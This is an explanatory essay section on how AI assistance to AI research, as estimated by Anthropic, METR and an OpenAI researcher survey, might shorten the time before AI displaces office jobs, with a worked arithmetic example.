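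### If AI speeds up AI research

These estimates start from when AI is good enough, which may come sooner if AI helps build its successors. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude itself provided some of the ratings behind this estimate.

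In an outside assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought AI's help probably explained most of the acceleration, but it had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. The gains may not extend to research with vaguer goals.

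In a survey of 101 OpenAI researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team to keep their AI agents for three months. If 60 people who have agents are worth 100 who don't, each person gets about 1.7 times as much done with agents. The researchers also complained of "AI slop" and the agents' poor research judgment. They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that the company's Codex agent helped produce some of the key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

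OpenAI says in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it has met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028. OpenAI doesn't expect overall research progress to keep up with its measures of coding and experiments, because research has other bottlenecks.

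Faster AI research would shorten only part of the time before office jobs are lost. Suppose AI needs three more years to become good enough for some kind of office work, and employers then need another three to test it, reorganise and reduce their staff. If research went 1.9 times as fast, the total would fall from six years to about four and a half. Even if AI became good enough tomorrow, employers would still need three years to make those changes.

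Better AI could shorten those three years too. A more reliable system needs less checking, and agents could interview experienced staff and write down what they know, which would remove one of the main obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Managers would still have to agree to the changes, and contracts and employment law would still apply. Progress might remain much slower in work that is hard to check, such as business strategy.

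AI companies will probably be the first to find out whether demand can protect jobs when AI does most of the work. They have the best agents and people who know how to use them, and no regulator stops them from automating their own research. OpenAI was still hiring in 2026, even though its median researcher valued the agents at 40% of the team. If it has an automated researcher in 2028 and still needs more people, that will be good evidence that demand can protect jobs.
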